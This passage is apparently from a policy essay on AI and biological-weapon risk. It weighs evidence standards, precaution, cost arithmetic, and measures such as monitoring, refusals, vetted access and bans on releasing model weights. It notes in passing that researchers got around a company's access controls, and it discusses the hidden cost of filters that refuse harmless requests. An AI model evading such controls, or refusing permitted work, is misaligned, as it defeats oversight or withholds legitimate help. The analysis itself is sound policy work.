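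Another commenter, who worked at SecureBio, argued that researchers cannot publish their best evidence if it would help an attacker. The blogger thought that anyone who wants laws based on secret evidence should be more open about everything else. The blogger wanted them to explain how they think AI contributes to the risk, state what would change their minds, and pay critics they trust to examine the case. This is a good answer, and it would not require anyone to publish dangerous details.

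The two sides also disagreed about what AI's help with weapons should be compared with. One supporter of open models doubted that AI's usefulness for making weapons mattered, because electric lighting and paper are useful too, and wanted evidence that AI helps more with weapons than with other things. Someone else replied that the right comparison is between attackers and defenders. That seems closer to what a government needs to know, because a technology could be much better for curing cancer than for making weapons and still leave people less safe from attacks. But a government would also have to weigh the cancer cures, as the blogger rightly insisted.

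The blogger argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters, which killed five people. The arithmetic is correct for attacks of that size, since a hundred would kill 500 people. But critics of open release mainly fear a pandemic, which could kill millions. One commenter also thought that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably be good enough to help a bioterrorist, so the benefits and the danger may arrive together.

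The blogger noted that Open Philanthropy had funded much of the research the essay criticised, including about $1.4 million for SecureBio and at least $5 million for GovAI. A commenter from another research group with the same funder could recall only one project that Open Philanthropy had asked the group to work on. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute that employed a researcher whose sceptical paper the blogger cited. Shared funding is a good reason to check whether a field has overlooked opposing evidence, but it doesn't show that a result is wrong.

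### The case against waiting for evidence

Casper and colleagues raise the same suspicion about the other side. They found that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article on evidence-based policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The researchers have since disclosed such interests. Casper and colleagues compare demands for more evidence about AI with how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years.

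The comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. Tobacco companies denied a danger that was already killing their customers. In biology, some of the most prominent warnings come from AI companies, and nobody has confirmed any deaths. A call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic or a sensible response to weak studies, and readers cannot tell which from its wording. The history of tobacco does show that governments should not let the industry decide when there is enough evidence.

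Their stronger argument is that existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about test scores than about attackers' behaviour. A record of past safety is also weak evidence against an unprecedented failure, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful launches. Policy based only on existing evidence will neglect dangers that are hard to study or that companies prefer not to examine.

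Companies may have a reason not to look for evidence that their products are dangerous. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect could count against them in court. An AI company that never runs an uplift trial likewise has no bad trial result to explain. Requiring proof of danger before any regulation would reward that company for not testing. Requiring every developer to assess the risk and document the results would remove much of that advantage.

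Someone can consistently think that current studies show little danger and that governments should require better ones, so this is not simply a dispute between sceptics and alarmists. Stephen Casper co-wrote both *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues, and Bommasani also contributed to the review.

Good evidence may arrive too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend a particular policy, and the dilemma alone does not favour either side. SecureBio argues that critics who hold out for stronger evidence rarely consider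 the harm that waiting could cause. A similar criticism could apply to supporters of early action who ignore the drawbacks of a measure that stays in force after it is no longer justified.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to strong precaution. He argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and elsewhere that it forbids both action and inaction, because both carry risks. If a regulator delays a new medicine until it is certainly safe, some patients may die without it, so a principle that forbids creating any serious risk would prohibit both approving the medicine and delaying it. He thought people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others.

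The objection applies to AI and biology. A chatbot that answers detailed questions about viruses might help an attacker, but one that refuses might delay a vaccine. Strong precaution would forbid both answering and refusing if each could contribute to a catastrophe. People who invoke it usually apply it only to new technology, and so assume that the existing situation is safe.

Weak precaution largely escapes this problem. Principle 15 does not require eliminating every risk, and it covers only cost-effective measures, so supporters of a measure have to consider its costs. They can also choose measures that are reversible and proportionate to the threat. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower form of precaution for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided that people consider the costs. Proportionality still requires a rough judgement about how likely the harm is,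 so this kind of precaution reduces the need for evidence but does not remove it.

### Matching the evidence to the measure

These considerations lead to a middle position, in which cheap, reversible measures need little evidence and costly, lasting ones need much more. Under the decision rule, a measure that costs ten times as much must meet a bar ten times as high. A further calculation shows why reversibility also matters.

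Suppose a measure costs 1 unit a year. It averts expected losses of 10 units a year if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, and a year of research will settle whether the danger is real. If a government can drop the measure after that year, adopting it now makes sense when the probability that the danger is real is above 10%, because 10% of 10 units equals the measure's cost of 1 unit.

Now suppose the measure would be impossible to remove for 20 years. Adopting it at once has an expected benefit of 20(10q − 1). The alternative is to wait a year and adopt it for the remaining 19 years only if the danger turns out to be real, which has an expected benefit of 19q(10 − 1). Adopting it at once is better only if

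20(10q − 1) > 19q(10 − 1)

which gives q > 20/29, or about 69%. The danger, the yearly cost and the effectiveness are the same in both cases, but the lasting measure needs a probability nearly seven times as high. The gap would be smaller if research took longer or produced an unclear answer, because waiting would then be less useful.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information.

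They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. California's SB 53 has since added others at state level. They regard the burden of unnecessary paperwork as practically negligible. This may be too optimistic for biology, where a detailed report of a model's capabilities might help an attacker. Some reports would therefore have to go only to a secure government office.

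### Four measures

The table applies the decision rule to four possible measures, comparing each with doing nothing. All the costs and effects are invented, and the loss is 2,000 units.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of loss averted | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring of how people use models | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Refusing some research questions from everyone | 3 | 25% | 0.6% |
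| Answering those questions for vetted users only | 1 | 20% | 0.25% |
| A ban on releasing model weights | 40 | 40% | 5% |

In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, and every measure in the table except the ban would pass. His reviewers' median estimates imply an increase of 0.5 points, in which case refusing to answer the questions for anyone would also fail, though narrowly. Monitoring and vetted access pass with either estimate, so people can support them without agreeing on the probability.

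Monitoring needs the least evidence to justify it. It doesn't block research, a company can reduce it later, and it produces information about what people are trying to do. Its main harm is to privacy, and this can't be fully reversed, since deleting a company's logs doesn't undo a police visit to an innocent scientist. Weak evidence can therefore justify automatic checks and anonymous statistics, but reporting a named person should require evidence about that person. Monitoring also doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

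A company that refuses research questions can reverse that policy in a day by changing its filters. But the harm from refusals is nearly invisible, so nobody may notice that the filters are too strict. The blogger's two tests can help decide which questions to refuse. If a textbook answers the question just as well, refusing it protects nobody. If the question concerns a step that stops many would-be attackers, refusal could be worthwhile even without a trial proving uplift. Companies should also measure how often they refuse harmless requests, as Reflection AI did for its model Beam.

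**Vetted access** lets approved scientists ask questions that the public version refuses. In the table, it has a lower bar than refusing everyone because it avoids most of the harm to research. Moving from vetted access to refusing everyone costs 2 more units and averts another 5% of the loss, so the bar for that extra step is 2 / (0.05 × 2,000), or 2%. At a probability of 1%, refusing everyone is better than doing nothing but worse than vetted access. A strict measure should have to do better than the best milder one, a comparison that debates about AI safeguards often leave out.

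The benefit depends on how good the vetting is. The researchers in Anthropic's five cases got around its access controls, and an approved user could also turn out to be dangerous. Vetting may also exclude honest people, such as students and scientists in poorer countries without a well-known institution to vouch for them. A company could start with a small group of questions and expand or shrink it as evidence arrives, which makes vetted access a good candidate for early adoption.

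**A ban on releasing model weights** is the hardest of the four to judge, because both a ban and a release can be difficult to undo. Open models let researchers study how AI works, adapt it to their needs and keep sensitive data on their own computers. They also prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. A lasting ban would remove these benefits, so it needs strong evidence. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody can roll back a dangerous capability once it is online. By the logic of the 20-year example, an irreversible release also needs strong evidence, in this case that the model is safe enough.

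*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that if open models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, releasing them would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models had that ability. Most of these deaths come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, assuming COVID-19 killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points or deadlier pandemics. The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

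If a ban averted half of these deaths, it would save 50,000 lives a year and could justify a very high cost. But the estimate applies only to models that already give amateurs significant help, and the trials have not established that models do this. If there is a 10% chance that a particular model does, the expected saving falls to 5,000 lives a year. It would fall further if a similar open model were already available, because copies of that model would stay in circulation.

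A ban that covered only chatbots would also miss many biological design tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open-source. These open-source tools make up about one in seven of the best-performing tools.

Delaying the release of one model until someone has tested it needs much less evidence than a general ban. People lose a few months of that model's benefits, and the developer can still release it afterwards.

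Supporters of open models doubt such restrictions would stay temporary. When a commenter on *Propaganda or Science* proposed temporary regulation while researchers ran better tests, the blogger answered that regulations almost always get stricter over time. In 2023, another commenter thought a ban on open models more capable than GPT-4 was quite possible within two years. No such ban followed, and companies have since released far more capable open models. The fear that temporary rules will become permanent is still reasonable, and lawmakers can reduce it by giving each restriction an expiry date, so that anyone who wants to extend it must present new evidence.
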